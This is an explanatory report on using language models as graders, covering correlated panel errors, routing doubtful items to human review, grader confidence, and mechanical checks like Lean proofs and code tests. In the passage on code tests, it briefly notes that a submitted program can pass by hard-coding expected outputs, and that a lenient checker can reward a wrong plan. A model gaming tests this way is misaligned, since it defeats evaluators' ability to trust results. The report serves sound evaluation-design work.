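Every grader on a panel can get the same item wrong. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, had language models sort sentences into four levels of plausibility. For example, a hockey player catching a soccer ball on a soccer field is meant to be "somewhat implausible". The 11 graders came from six models, most of them tested both with and without extended reasoning. All 11 misjudged the same five of the 30 somewhat implausible sentences. A majority vote of the six better graders was right on 48% of these 30 sentences, while the best of the six alone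 was right on 57%. For the other five graders, the figures were 33% and 47%.

Baghel and colleagues blame ambiguous sentences, and the eight human raters also disagreed most about this group. *STRIVE* is therefore stronger evidence that voting can't settle unclear items than that the graders all lacked the same knowledge.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a panel would correct the errors another grader was most confident about. For JEV and a similar fast grader, Perplexity's Decider, they selected the 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of human ratings. Three ordinary language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then rated the same items. Their median rating repeated the Decider's wrong answer on 73 of the 84 items and JEV's on 82 of 84. The three models' individual ratings repeated the Decider's errors 86.5%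 of the time, compared with 47.9% if the errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because only five of the 72 Decider errors on items with several human raters were on items where the raters were unanimous. A separate test on health advice avoids this problem, because the physicians agreed on all 12 of the items where the Decider was most confidently wrong. Errors still overlapped on these clear items, but much less. The three language models repeated the Decider's answer in 16 of 36 verdicts, when about nine would be expected by chance.

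No median panel in the study was significantly more accurate than its best member. But *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which three models combined agreed with expert marks better than the best of them did alone, by up to 0.15 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Those models had the full grading materials, which may have made their remaining errors less alike.

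A team building a panel should choose models that can answer questions the other members can't, and these may not be the most accurate models. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, GPT-6.1 solved 148 of the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed. The older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 of the remaining 45, while its more accurate successor, Opus 5.5, solved only 12. However, if only one member of a panel answers correctly, the others can outvote it, so its disagreement is more useful as a reason to have a person review the item.

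### Sending doubtful items to people

Human review corrects the most errors per answer reviewed when it goes to the answers the grader is likely to get wrong. The grader in the earlier comparison of models A and B makes about 108 errors on 1,000 of A's answers, and 82 of them are on the 200 answers to questions it can't solve. If people reviewed those 200 answers without making mistakes, about 26 errors would remain, compared with about 86 if they reviewed 200 answers chosen at random.

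Finding those 200 answers is difficult. A team with a good answer key could identify the unsolved questions, but it could also just give the key to the grader. Without a key, the team has to rely on indirect signs that the grader may be wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* escalates items where the grader's confidence is low and, for its smallest grader, items where the choice between two answers changes when their order is swapped. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), which grades with a committee of small programs, escalates items where the programs disagree, all abstain or produce a combined probability near 50%. Predicting difficulty from the text alone has so far worked only a little better than chance.

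In these studies, doubtful items go to a stronger model instead of a person, but the results still show how well the signals work. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdicts when it was confident and sent the rest to GPT-6. With a confidence threshold fixed in advance, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 pairs of answers and cost 41% as much. The combination worked less well on prose without a reference answer and on pairs designed to mislead graders by their style.

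Weak graders are worse at recognising their own errors. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, sending on the items that a 4-billion-parameter grader was least confident about was only 1.5 to 5 points better than sending on the same number at random. On one test, this grader had to send on 80% of the items to come within a point of Anthropic's Opus, while JEV got equally close by sending on 10%.

Even a capable grader's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, JEV disagreed with the human label on 83% of the items about how engaging a chatbot's reply was, with an average confidence of 0.72, and it was wrong about as often when it was more confident. On the factual accuracy of long answers, it tended to be more confident when it was wrong (an AUC of 0.41). Rao and Callison-Burch picked out these criteria after seeing the results, but they noticed that confidence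 failed mostly where JEV's errors went in one direction. This pattern is plausible because a grader that consistently applies the wrong standard can be wrong without being uncertain.

For this reason, people should also review a random sample of confident verdicts. If 10% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error.

Human review depends on what reviewers see first as well as on which items they get. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw a system's assessment before giving their own and usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The article warns that time pressure makes this worse, and that using the reviewers' corrections as examples for the grader feeds the bias back into it.

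As a precaution, reviewers can record a verdict before they see the grader's. They can then read its reasoning and change their minds, as long as the team keeps both the first verdict and the revised one.

Independent review has its own weaknesses. According to the same article, people find it hard to give one score to a long answer under complex criteria, and they often revise the criteria as they go. The article recommends having experts list the information that a good answer to each question must contain, then having a language model check answers for it. The list is a kind of answer key, so it can also be incomplete, but it makes the experts' standard explicit.

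A human-written reference answer can be reused to grade every later model, while a human review covers only one model's answer. If writing the reference takes an hour and reviewing an answer takes five minutes, writing the reference saves time once more than 12 models take the test.

### Checks that do not depend on the grader's knowledge

A computer can check some answers without a grader. It can run code on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. It can also check a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from explicit rules. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, even if no available grader could have solved the problem.

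Lean does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. A careless translation can turn a false claim into a provable one, for example because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone still has to read the formal statement and check that the proof hasn't introduced extra assumptions. One careful reading of the statement is enough for all candidate models if the benchmark supplies it, but every translation needs checking if each model writes its own.

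Tests check code only on the inputs they include. A program can pass them all and still fail on an empty list, or pass because it hard-codes the expected outputs instead of solving the general problem. Tests for correct output also don't measure whether the code is secure or easy to maintain.

The program used as the standard in *AgentJudgeBench* shows how much a mechanical check can miss. Verma and colleagues had a person mark 120 of the hard tasks, and the program agreed with that person on 92.7% of the individual scores. Agreement was only 82.5% on parameters, the details an agent passes to each tool, because the program penalised extra parameters that the tools allowed and the person accepted. The program is also too lenient because it compares only the names of parameters, not their values, so a plan that books a flight to the wrong city could still get full marks.

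Word-for-word matching against the answer key, the simplest mechanical check, errs almost entirely by rejecting correct answers. In a pilot test by Feng and colleagues, it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to accept exact matches and send everything else to a grader that has the key, as Sharma and colleagues did.

A team that uses exact matching first and a grader for the remaining answers should validate the grader only on those remaining answers. If exact matching correctly settles 40% of the answers and the grader agrees with people on 80% of the rest, the combined system has an agreement rate of 88%, which overstates the grader's own rate. The grader's rate may be lower still on the questions it can't solve.
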